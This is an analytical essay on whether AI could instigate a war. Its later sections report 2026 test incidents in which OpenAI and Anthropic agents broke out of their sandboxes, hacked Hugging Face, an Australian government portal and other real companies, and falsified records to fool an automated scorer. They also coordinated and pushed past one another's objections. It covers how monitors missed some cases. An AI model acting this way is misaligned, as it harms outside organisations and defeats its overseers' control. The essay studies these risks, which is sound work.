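This scenario fails as an example of catalytic war, because the executives end up fighting their own government and the foreign war they had encouraged never becomes the main conflict. Finding the instigator starts a war because the company is strong enough to resist arrest, whereas an ordinary company would face a police raid and a trial.

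AI matters to the story mainly because robots have given the company its own economy and defence force. The most critical employees have already resigned, and those who remain are more loyal to the company than to the country. Critch and Tsimerman present the story as a possibility to guard against and do not estimate its probability. The story depends on companies acquiring military power that none has today.

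### Why no loss of control is needed

In all these accounts the AI systems can do exactly what their users ask. Critch and Tsimerman sort intentional disasters by who meant to kill, with separate categories for states, institutions, individuals and AI systems. Only the last requires an AI system with an aim of its own. They put each scenario in the first category that fits, and the human categories come before the AI one, so a plot that executives and their AI system both intended would count as the institution's.

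Anyone who doubts that an AI system will escape its developers' control will find it easier to believe that people would instigate the attacks and use AI as their instrument. Progress in making AI systems follow instructions does little to reduce this risk, because people staging or disguising an attack want an obedient system. Developers would need to make their systems refuse requests to help with such attacks, or notice who was making them. Neither precaution helps much against a government that runs its own models.

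### The risk of retaliation

Johnson's article addresses means but leaves open the question of motive. Governments have long been able to forge documents and hire saboteurs. The main argument against catalytic war was that a government would not risk losing its country to retaliation, not that the tools were too expensive.

A simple inequality shows how strong this deterrent can be. Suppose that a plot is certain to cause the war. Let *G* be what the instigator gains if its role stays secret, *L* what it loses if someone discovers it, and *d* the chance of discovery. The plot is worth attempting only if (1 − *d*)*G* > *dL*, or

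*d* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If discovery would do 99 times as much harm as success would do good, the instigator has to be more than 99% sure of staying hidden for the attempt to be worthwhile. The ratio may be higher still for a state that could lose its capital. The cost of the forgery is too small to matter in comparison. AI therefore has to reduce the chance of discovery to make a state more likely to try, and investigators can use AI as well.

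The argument is weaker for instigators with little to lose. Kahn's desperate state might accept a high chance of discovery, and some terrorists might welcome it. Terrorists have historically lacked the means, so AI could make the biggest difference for them. But few groups want a nuclear war, and Johnson does not examine how many do. Criminals want to survive and enjoy their money, and a group that works for a government exposes that government to retaliation. A falsely suspected state can also help defeat the plot. Johnson notes that if it can clearly identify the attackers, it might show that it was not involved by taking military action against them.

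States do use AI to deceive, but in some of the best-documented recent cases they were already at war, not outsiders trying to make two other states fight. Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025) concludes that an Israeli government body, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran an AI-enabled influence operation against Iran during the June 2025 war. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Polina Sinovets argues that Russia's disinformation about a Ukrainian "dirty bomb" in October 2022, which included deepfakes, risked a war between Russia and NATO.

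Small deceptions are much less risky for those who attempt them. The operators of AWDnews faced no military retaliation, and Reuters could not locate them even after two years. A former State Department intelligence official told Defense One that the United States had since given up important tools for detecting foreign influence and was "largely flying blind". Because penalties are low and detection is weak, such attempts are likely to continue, and one could coincide with a real crisis. The people responsible might have wanted only to embarrass a rival or strain an alliance. A war that began this way would be inadvertent, like the third-party accidents Acton describes. The threat of retaliation would have done little to prevent it, because nobody had planned a war.

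## The view that the route is unlikely, or that error is the greater danger

Some sceptics doubt that an AI system could turn a provocation into a catastrophe, because governments have safeguards and even nuclear weapons have physical limits. Others think AI may well help to start a war, but by mistake and without an instigator. P. W. Singer, an American writer on war and technology, holds a version of both views. In an essay for AI Frontiers, he criticised the fixation on machines launching nuclear weapons.

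### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In May 2025 the American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, explains its method in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Forecasters often put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 between zero and 10%, and the team doubted that such figures were much use to policymakers.

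The standard for extinction was very high, since the collapse of society did not count. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population.

The team examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the three ways the team thought AI might lead to nuclear use. A government might deliberately introduce AI models into its nuclear decision-making. An AI system might take control of that process without authorisation, probably through computer networks and when safeguards were weak. Or AI might deceive the decision-makers, which is closest to the hypothesis of an AI instigator.

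RAND divides this deception into "soft" and "hard" disinformation. Soft disinformation is messaging about adversaries and political systems that persuades decision-makers that a nuclear strike is necessary. Hard disinformation is manipulated technical data or signals. The false Israeli threat that alarmed Pakistan's defence minister was soft, while a fake missile track on a warning screen would be hard. Operators can check a missile track against other sensors, but they have no equivalent check for a story about a rival's intentions, particularly one that confirms what a leader already believes.

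A bombing that the instigator pays for doesn't fit neatly into either category. The explosion is real and the technical data about it are accurate, but the attacker's apparent identity is the only false element.

The study found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints" and cause extinction through nuclear war. The constraints in Vermeer's explanation are physical and geographic, rather than safeguards such as launch codes. Even if an AI system launched all of the 12,000-plus warheads that nine countries possess, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. People live too far apart for the weapons to hit everyone. Burning the most fuel-dense areas would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

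Vermeer assumes for the sake of argument that every nuclear warhead is launched in a war he calls "cataclysmic", and asks whether anyone would survive. He takes the launch as given, so his argument has little bearing on whether AI could start a nuclear war.

RAND was less reassuring about the other two threats. It could not rule out extinction by pathogens, and it judged that a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. Its nuclear finding covers nuclear weapons used alone, but The Sociable quotes a passage in which RAND considers a pathogen combined with nuclear strikes on the surviving population centres. In another quoted passage, RAND warns of "a high risk of extinction" after a collapse because the survivors would be far more vulnerable to the next disaster.

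### A catastrophe short of extinction

RAND's team concluded that an AI system would need four things to wipe out humanity: the goal of doing so, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without human support.

Starting a catalytic war requires much less than Vermeer's extinction scenarios do. The AI system needs an objective that a crisis would serve, but this could be as limited as protecting its computing resources. It must be able to persuade people and conceal its role, but it doesn't need control over missiles, because governments launch them. Nor does it need to be able to survive without people, because it might want only a crisis and misjudge how far the crisis would go. A nuclear war could also happen by accident, whereas Vermeer stresses that none of his extinction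 scenarios could.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, criticizes the study on different grounds. It argues that those who seize power seldom kill everybody in the territory they want. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants. It says an AI system that gained control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any method and at any speed.

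The Rotterdam comparison leaves out the German army, which had already invaded the Netherlands. Germany's threat to bomb more cities was credible because it had the aircraft to do it. An AI system would need some comparable force before a small number of deaths could make a country give up. The Observatory suggests that such a system could manipulate the media, or rob banks and cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people, but concedes that this is speculative and that calculation can do little to settle it.

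A reader who commented on the essay thought the Observatory had changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to means of killing everyone. The Observatory replied that control makes killing everyone easier, and that an AI system in control would be in no hurry. The commenter has a point about the scope of RAND's study. But a war between the United States and China would be a catastrophe even if humanity survived and no AI system ever gained control, so the hypothesis of catalytic war does not depend on which of them is right.

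The Observatory considers the full RAND report more nuanced than Vermeer's commentary. By its reading, RAND treats two of the three nuclear pathways as serious risks: deceiving people who have authority over nuclear weapons, and taking unauthorised control of the weapons. RAND stops short of calling them extinction risks only because it thinks a single nuclear winter is unlikely to kill everyone. Citing the study as evidence that AI deception poses no nuclear danger would therefore misrepresent it.

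RAND and its critics disagree more about policy. Vermeer opposes halting AI development as a precaution, because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety, which he thinks are worthwhile even for people who doubt that AI could cause extinction. The Observatory considers this an irresponsible "wait and see" approach. Cutting nuclear arsenals would reduce the damage from a catalytic war, whoever provoked it, but would not make one harder to provoke.

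### Leaders who keep the decision to themselves

Singer's one point of optimism is that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. His essay begins with a King's College London study in which language models in simulated international crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. He does not dispute the result, but argues that no government would put a model in that position.

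Some of Singer's reasons are technical. A system that made nuclear decisions would have to withstand manipulated data from opponents, which engineers have found very hard to achieve, and there are no past nuclear wars to train it on. American law calls for a human to stay involved in nuclear decisions, and Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle. But laws can change, so Singer puts more weight on politics. He argues that leaders who would not let an AI system choose a Supreme Court nominee will not let it make the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorize a launch. Singer also cites a review of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

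Armed forces also have little use for AI in that role. They want it to find and strike moving targets repeatedly, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners choose in advance.

All this is a convincing argument against a machine that gives the order, but a much less convincing one against an AI instigator. Leaders may well refuse to follow an AI system's advice "contrary to their own judgment", as Singer writes, but false evidence would shape that judgement. Singer gives manipulated data as a reason for distrusting machines, but it can mislead people too. He says himself that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including some with nuclear weapons.

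### Danger without a plot

Singer warns that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war because it intensifies arms races, encourages miscalculation and shortens the time for decisions.

Countries have often tolerated being behind in an arms race. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 capital ships to Britain's 29, yet its navy still fought the Royal Navy to a draw at Jutland in 1916. China deters the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700. Singer thinks leaders would not tolerate a similar gap in AI, because they believe whoever falls behind may never catch up. They would also have trouble measuring the gap, because analysts can count ships and warheads but can only roughly estimate from a rival's data centres what its AI systems can do in battle.

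A rival's military strength is easy to exaggerate when it is poorly measured. During the Cold War, Americans came to believe in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Both beliefs were false, and they arose without a third party planting them. Singer says they contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Singer considers self-deception more dangerous than deliberate deception, though he notes that recent Chinese wargames have practised distorting what an opponent's AI systems perceive. Language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, and the civilian models that armed forces are adopting were trained mostly on the open internet. Military data would not solve the problem, since no two wars are alike. People can also be too confident about what a new technology will do. Before the First World War, many believed that railways and fast-firing artillery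 favoured the attacker, which encouraged a rush to war, but these technologies turned out to favour the defender. Singer sees a similar belief today, that AI gives the advantage to whoever strikes first.

New missiles are reducing the time leaders have to make decisions. Boost-glide weapons steer around sensors and defences with the help of AI, and get much closer to their targets before anyone detects them. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify a nuclear attack and choose a response, and Singer expects these weapons to cut that to less than ten. He adds that leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis, some of the most dangerous American proposals came in the first days, and there was time to discard them.

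Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, make a related case with more emphasis on psychology. Paul Slovic studies how people judge risks, and Herbert Lin described catalytic escalation in cyberspace in 2012. They argue that current AI systems could trigger a nuclear war by amplifying blind spots in human thinking, speeding up escalation spirals and overwhelming decision-makers with information. More data about likely casualties would not correct psychic numbing, a blind spot Slovic has long studied, in which people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake.

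Two states can escalate toward war without any deception. Suppose state A disperses some of its aircraft as a precaution. State B's analysts, using software, detect this within minutes and report it as a possible preparation for attack. B raises its alert level, A's software detects the change, and each government now has accurate evidence that the other is getting ready for war. If the same steps took several days, diplomats might have time to explain the dispersal.

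Slovic and Lin's title dismisses the need for superintelligence or evil intent. That is a better reply to Clymer's story than to Panda's post, because Panda's agent is not superhuman and bears nobody any malice. But Panda's agent does have a plan, and escalation can spiral without one. The conditions that Singer, Slovic and Lin describe would also all help an instigator. A leader with eight minutes to decide has little time to discover a forgery, and it may take little to push two governments into war if they are already watching each other through fast software. A March 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists covers both possibilities, warning that AI may overload analysts and shorten decisions, and that it may also exploit weaknesses in people and institutions.

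### The report about a Chinese ship

An incident made public in September 2026 closely fits the argument about error. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Four people familiar with the episode described it to CNN.

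According to Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the mistake began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined publicly available information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst did not notice the error and used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, which apparently made it look like any other report.

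Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board it, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. Officials discovered the error just before the planned operation, according to CNN's text, which is quoted at length in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They looked more closely at the analyst's report, found that the analyst had used AI to help produce it, and traced the claim about the cargo to the chatbot's error. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

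One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's questions, so the public account depends on anonymous sources. It leaves out who first became suspicious and why.

"Almost started a war" is one person's judgement. For a war to start, the Americans would have had to board the ship, China would have had to respond with force instead of a protest, and both governments would have had to refuse to back down afterwards. The Maritime Executive's assessment seems fairer. It described a serious diplomatic incident as almost certain if the boarding had gone ahead, and a wider conflict as possible in the wrong circumstances.

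Biddle goes much further, writing that the incident could have led to human extinction, and contrasts it with the vague stories that people in the AI industry tell about rogue machines. RAND's finding counts against the extinction claim, because even an all-out nuclear war would probably leave survivors. His main point, which does not depend on this exaggeration, is that the chatbot was under direct human supervision when it nearly misled the United States into a confrontation with a nuclear power, and that the incident attracted far less attention than the possibility that AI systems might develop bad intentions.

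### What each side can take from the case

The speed of the military response is the most troubling part for anyone who worries about an instigator. A false claim from one analyst's chatbot put military aircraft in the air without anyone having to break into a weapons system or impersonate a general. Singer notes that the war with Iran may have been partly about nuclear weapons, so officers might have expected to find a ship full of nuclear components. A falsehood designed to be believed might get further than this accidental one did.

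But this falsehood started inside the US military, with an employee who had access to secret material and whose reports commanders were used to trusting. An outsider would first have to get false information into that channel, and the case is much weaker evidence of how hard that would be than of how commanders treated a bad report once they had it.

Sceptics can reply that the safeguard worked. Officials checked the source before anyone boarded the ship, using the ordinary method of asking what a claim was based on. The military did not simply act on the first report, even though it was at war and the subject was nuclear weapons.

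This is less reassuring if the same check would miss a deliberate deception. The chatbot's claim had no evidence behind it, so it was easy to disprove once somebody checked. An instigator would try to plant supporting evidence for investigators to find. But every extra piece of false evidence can conflict with records the instigator does not control, such as port logs or another country's satellite images. A plot can also be exposed through its cover story, payments or accomplices, none of which an error involves. So a plot may be more likely than an error to survive the first check, but a thorough investigation has more chances to expose it.

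The officials also had time to check. A cargo ship moves slowly, and the Americans could have postponed the boarding by a day without losing much. The boost-glide missiles that worry Singer would leave only minutes, so the case is weak evidence that checking would succeed under a missile warning.

In the case CNN reported, a chatbot answered a question incorrectly. This isn't evidence about whether an AI system would want a crisis, and no attack took place, so none was disguised. Of the conditions the hypothesis requires, the case is relevant only to how long a falsehood lasts and how leaders react to it. Even then, as far as CNN reported, the case ended before political leaders made a decision.

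### How often errors and plots occur

According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before. This supports the view that errors are more common than plots, because no one has yet documented a plot by an AI system to start a war. It also suggests that the risk from each error is small, since none of the earlier errors is known to have caused a conflict.

Frequency alone does not determine which danger is greater. If 100 serious intelligence errors occurred each year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to war, they would add about 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk. One plot every 20 years would add just as much if it had a 1 in 50 chance of succeeding. These numbers are invented to illustrate the comparison. If errors are 2,000 times as frequent as plots, the sceptics are right only if a plot is less than 2,000 times as likely as an error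 to end in war. That ratio could be large because a plotter can choose the timing and the target, but nobody has measured it.

The number of errors may well grow. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI. In April, Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported that the agency's deputy director expected AI "co-workers" in all of its analytic platforms within two years. Even if better models cut the share of faulty reports to a tenth of its current level, a hundredfold rise in AI-written reports would produce ten times as many faulty ones. Schuler notes that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems with different safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying their output.

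The evidence so far favours the sceptics on likelihood. Errors like those Singer, Slovic and Lin describe have happened, and one of them sent aircraft into the air. An AI system that plots a war is still a conjecture. But many of the weaknesses that turn an error into a crisis would also help a plot, including hurried commanders and reports so polished that readers miss the lack of evidence. A rule that officers must trace every AI-written claim to its source would have stopped the ship report much earlier. It would offer less protection against a forged document that looked authentic at its source, and very little against a real bomb planted with false evidence of who was responsible.

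## Whether an AI system would try

An AI system could start a war only if it had a reason to cause a crisis and enough independence to act on that reason. The best evidence on both comes from 2026, when models built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Each model was working on an assigned task, and nobody had asked it to attack the organisation it broke into.

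### The incidents at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each running copy of a model, or agent, had to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have had no solution, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The tests ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products.

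OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline, but they found ways to reach the internet and communicate through a message board. Many of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The three investigators, from the AI evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

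The agents had worked out the test answers within hours, so finding them was not the main purpose of the attack. After reading a paper about the test, the agents expected an automated scorer to reject any answer obtained by cheating. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in getting at the scorer or learning how it worked. OpenAI had never used the check they expected, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and passed.

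Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. A security alert at OpenAI on 19 July led staff to the agents, which by then had administrator control of one of the company's research clusters. One internal team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what was happening. OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible, paused some of its training and began to require automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

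Outside testers found two more cases, which OpenAI (2026) described in August. At the UK's AI Security Institute, an OpenAI model used real external accounts and services while trying to complete an exercise in a simulated network. The institute's monitoring detected the activity three days after the test began, and staff contained it within about an hour. In a test by the security company Irregular, a model attacked a real website whose address matched the name of the test's fictional target.

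In an incident closer to international politics, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, on 18 June, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). The breach did not extend to individuals' medical records, according to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, but the Australian government did not learn of it for almost three months. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the access and the company's handling of it. Days later, the company disclosed another hack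 of an Australian agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

Australia is an American ally and was not in a crisis with anyone. If the portal had belonged to a rival's defence ministry, three months of silence from an American company could have been far more dangerous. That would still have been an accident of the kind Acton describes, because the agent was looking for health statistics.

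### The incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations. In exercises similar to OpenAI's, the models had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company. They were told they had no internet access, but Irregular's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

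Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped once it concluded the target was real. The two organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review.

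It later found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it blamed the test setup more than the models, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, it concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

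### Overreach or dangerous goals

On one reading, the models went too far in carrying out tasks that people had given them. Biddle compares what happened in the tests to a guided missile veering off course after humans have launched it. Anthropic's assessment mostly supports this reading, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack were among the 198 that no model had solved, so the misbehavior came largely from agents that could not solve their tasks.

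Others see early signs of dangerous goals, and the OpenAI case offers more evidence for that view than Anthropic's cases do. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access that might be useful to the group. Others gave up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn something. Nobody had given them the goal of helping one another. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified. In their scans, Wijk and her colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human, although many had written that the attack was outside their task.

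The evidence fits overreach better. Agents mostly helped one another cheat on the same test, and the falsified records were experiments in deceiving an automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people.

The agent in Panda's scenario needs no malice either, only instrumental reasoning, so the lack of malice is only partly reassuring. The OpenAI agents reasoned this way when they broke into a company because they thought access would help with something else. But no one has shown that they had an aim that would have continued after the test.

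### Evidence that would separate the two readings

It would help to know whether agents keep acquiring access after finishing their task, or when the task is easy. An agent that was only overreaching to complete its task should not. In a related OpenAI experiment, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software setup of the public ChatGPT. This suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on circumstances, but a model that behaved well only when it recognised the safeguards would produce the same result.

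It is also unknown whether the agents would be willing to do worse harm. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether they would have gone further under other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the responsible model, and that the training then reinforced it. This suggests that the model learned to get high scores by any available means. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to investigate the motives behind the most serious incidents and trace how training and deployment produced them.

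The independent investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the next six days, when the agents attacked OpenAI's own network and gained control of the research cluster. Their reasons matter a great deal here, because a system trying to secure its own future would presumably start with its developer's computers.

Even complete transcripts might not settle the question. The investigators had so much material that they relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse most of it. A model's written reasoning can also be misleading. Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation, but it was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Anthropic has given METR wide access for a further investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk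 Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was an earlier and more limited outside review, based only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing.

### What a self-sustaining agent would need

All these agents ran on computers that their developers or testers could switch off. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a self-sustaining agent must be able to "economically sustain and extend" its operation. To do that, it needs an income, computing power to spend it on, and a way to keep running if it loses any one machine or account.

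The incidents include one small test of whether a model can get money. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account and tried several ways of getting the money for it. All of them failed, and it found a free email provider instead. One failure during a hacking exercise is weak evidence of how much a model could earn from honest online work, but it shows that even a small sum can be hard to get for software with no bank account.

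Computing is a bigger obstacle. The OpenAI agents took over a customer's workspace at Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base until they lost access on about 13 July. The workspace only carried out their commands, while the models kept running at OpenAI. To leave its developer's computers altogether, an agent would need powerful hardware and a copy of its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. Anthropic says none of the models in its first three incidents copied itself out. An agent built on an openly published model would not have to steal its weights, and OpenAI expects such models to reach comparable abilities soon.

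The agents came closer to keeping a project going from one run to the next. One that had helped to start the message board handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and much more computing budget left, which then directed hundreds of others. A project can therefore continue after the agent that began it has stopped. But the attack quickly lost momentum when many of the runs, including those of the main coordinators, ended at once early on 12 July.

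METR has come closest to assessing the whole danger. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk of rogue deployments, in which AI agents operate without authorisation, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the report documented dozens of further incidents of misbehaviour. In a separate review that March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An early version of the model had broken into outside systems during a test that January, but nobody discovered this until August. The break-in did not happen in public use, so METR's point stands, but the lack of a known major incident is weaker evidence when incidents can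 go unnoticed for seven months.

The parts of a self-sustaining agent exist separately in rough form, but none of the 2026 incidents involved a complete agent. Computing that no developer controls is the largest missing part, and published models could supply much of it.

### From a harmful shortcut to a planned crisis

A model that breaks into a company to pass a test has shown that it will cause harm to reach a goal. To plot a war, a model would also need a goal that a crisis would advance, a plan for acting through people and governments, and weeks of sustained effort.

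The longest relevant effort lasted days. Anthropic's runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and the attack on Hugging Face took about three days from the first working credentials to the loss of access. A longer effort has more chances to fail. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent has a 10% chance each day of stopping because it refuses to continue, makes a fatal mistake or sets off an alarm. It would have a 73% chance of lasting three days, but only an 11% chance of lasting three weeks. A large group of agents can replace members that drop out, but each additional member also gives outsiders another way to discover a secret plot.

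The OpenAI agents organised themselves impressively, dividing the work, assigning tasks and recruiting volunteers for risky experiments. But they also got in one another's way, made confident predictions that were wrong, and spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. An equally basic mistake about how a government would react could ruin a political plot. Someone attacking software can quickly see whether an attempt has worked, but a foreign ministry may take a week to respond, and its public response may not be its real one.

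Formal tests also suggest limits. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. But the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed newer models. Skill at research is also only a rough guide to skill at political manipulation, which depends more on judging people.

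Acting independently may be less of a barrier than planning. OpenAI's agents left their first note for one another on 12 May, and the company did not understand the full problem until July. Monitoring has improved since, and OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. But another of its new monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

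### Whether a model would refuse

None of the incidents tested whether a model would take part in violence, but they contain some evidence about restraint. A few OpenAI agents read the message board, described the attack as unethical and left. One agent avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's servers, although it kept using stolen credentials. Another proposed politely emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get information), and the first agent dropped it.

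The veto is striking because the agents were willing to hack a company but not to send a misleading email to a stranger. A plot to provoke a war would depend on deceiving people, so a strong reluctance to deceive would be a real obstacle. But one exchange cannot show that the reluctance is strong, and other agents deliberately described malicious files in innocent terms. More than 90% of the message board's established users joined the attack, so most objections made little difference.

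An agent that objects could also give in under pressure. One agent paused because it thought an action would do unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission and continued. In a plot divided among many agents, each might see only a harmless-looking piece of the work and a message from another agent saying someone had approved it.

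Tests of whether models refuse users' violent requests would measure something slightly different from whether an AI system would try to start a war, since in the hypothesis nobody asks it to. Data on misuse has the same limitation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers people's attempts to use Claude for influence operations, cyberattacks and other harm between December 2025 and August 2026. These attempts are evidence that people want this kind of help, which matters if humans are the instigators, but not that a model would begin such an operation by itself.

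The case of Mythos 5 suggests that an AI system might cause a crisis without any hostile goal. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the malicious software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated and published it. A model taking part in a military or diplomatic exercise might make the same mistake and take real steps towards a confrontation that it treated as part of a game. It would then be the instigator, and a sincere objection to real violence would not stop it.

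## Whether people would help

An AI system can send messages, move money and break into computers, and it could hire people for physical tasks it cannot do itself, such as carrying a parcel or setting fire to a warehouse. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal study, argues that an AI agent that hires people gains "all the physical capabilities a human actor has access to", from driving a car to meeting someone in person.

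People might help because they share the instigator's aim, or think they do, or because they want the money. Others might act under threat, like the officials whom the AI system blackmails in Clymer's story, or be deceived about the task or whom it serves. These reasons often overlap, and deception comes in degrees. A courier who does not know what is in the box is wrong about the act itself, while an arsonist working for a foreign intelligence service may think he works for a criminal gang but still know he is committing arson. An AI instigator could manage with accomplices like the arsonist, because it would only have to hide who the employer is.

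### Sabotage in Europe since 2022

The closest human precedent is a series of arson attacks, attempted bombings and acts of vandalism in Europe that Western officials attribute to Russia, which denies the accusations. European governments expelled hundreds of Russian officers after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Russia has since handed much of the work to outsiders, according to *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026).

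A single plot can combine an organiser who believes in the cause with people who don't know whom they are working for. On the night of 20 March 2024, three people in their twenties set fire to a warehouse in east London, where one unit held humanitarian aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. They filmed the fire, and the video reached the organiser, Dylan Earl, who was in contact with the Russian paramilitary organisation Wagner. Earl knew they were working for Russia, but British investigators concluded that the other three did not.

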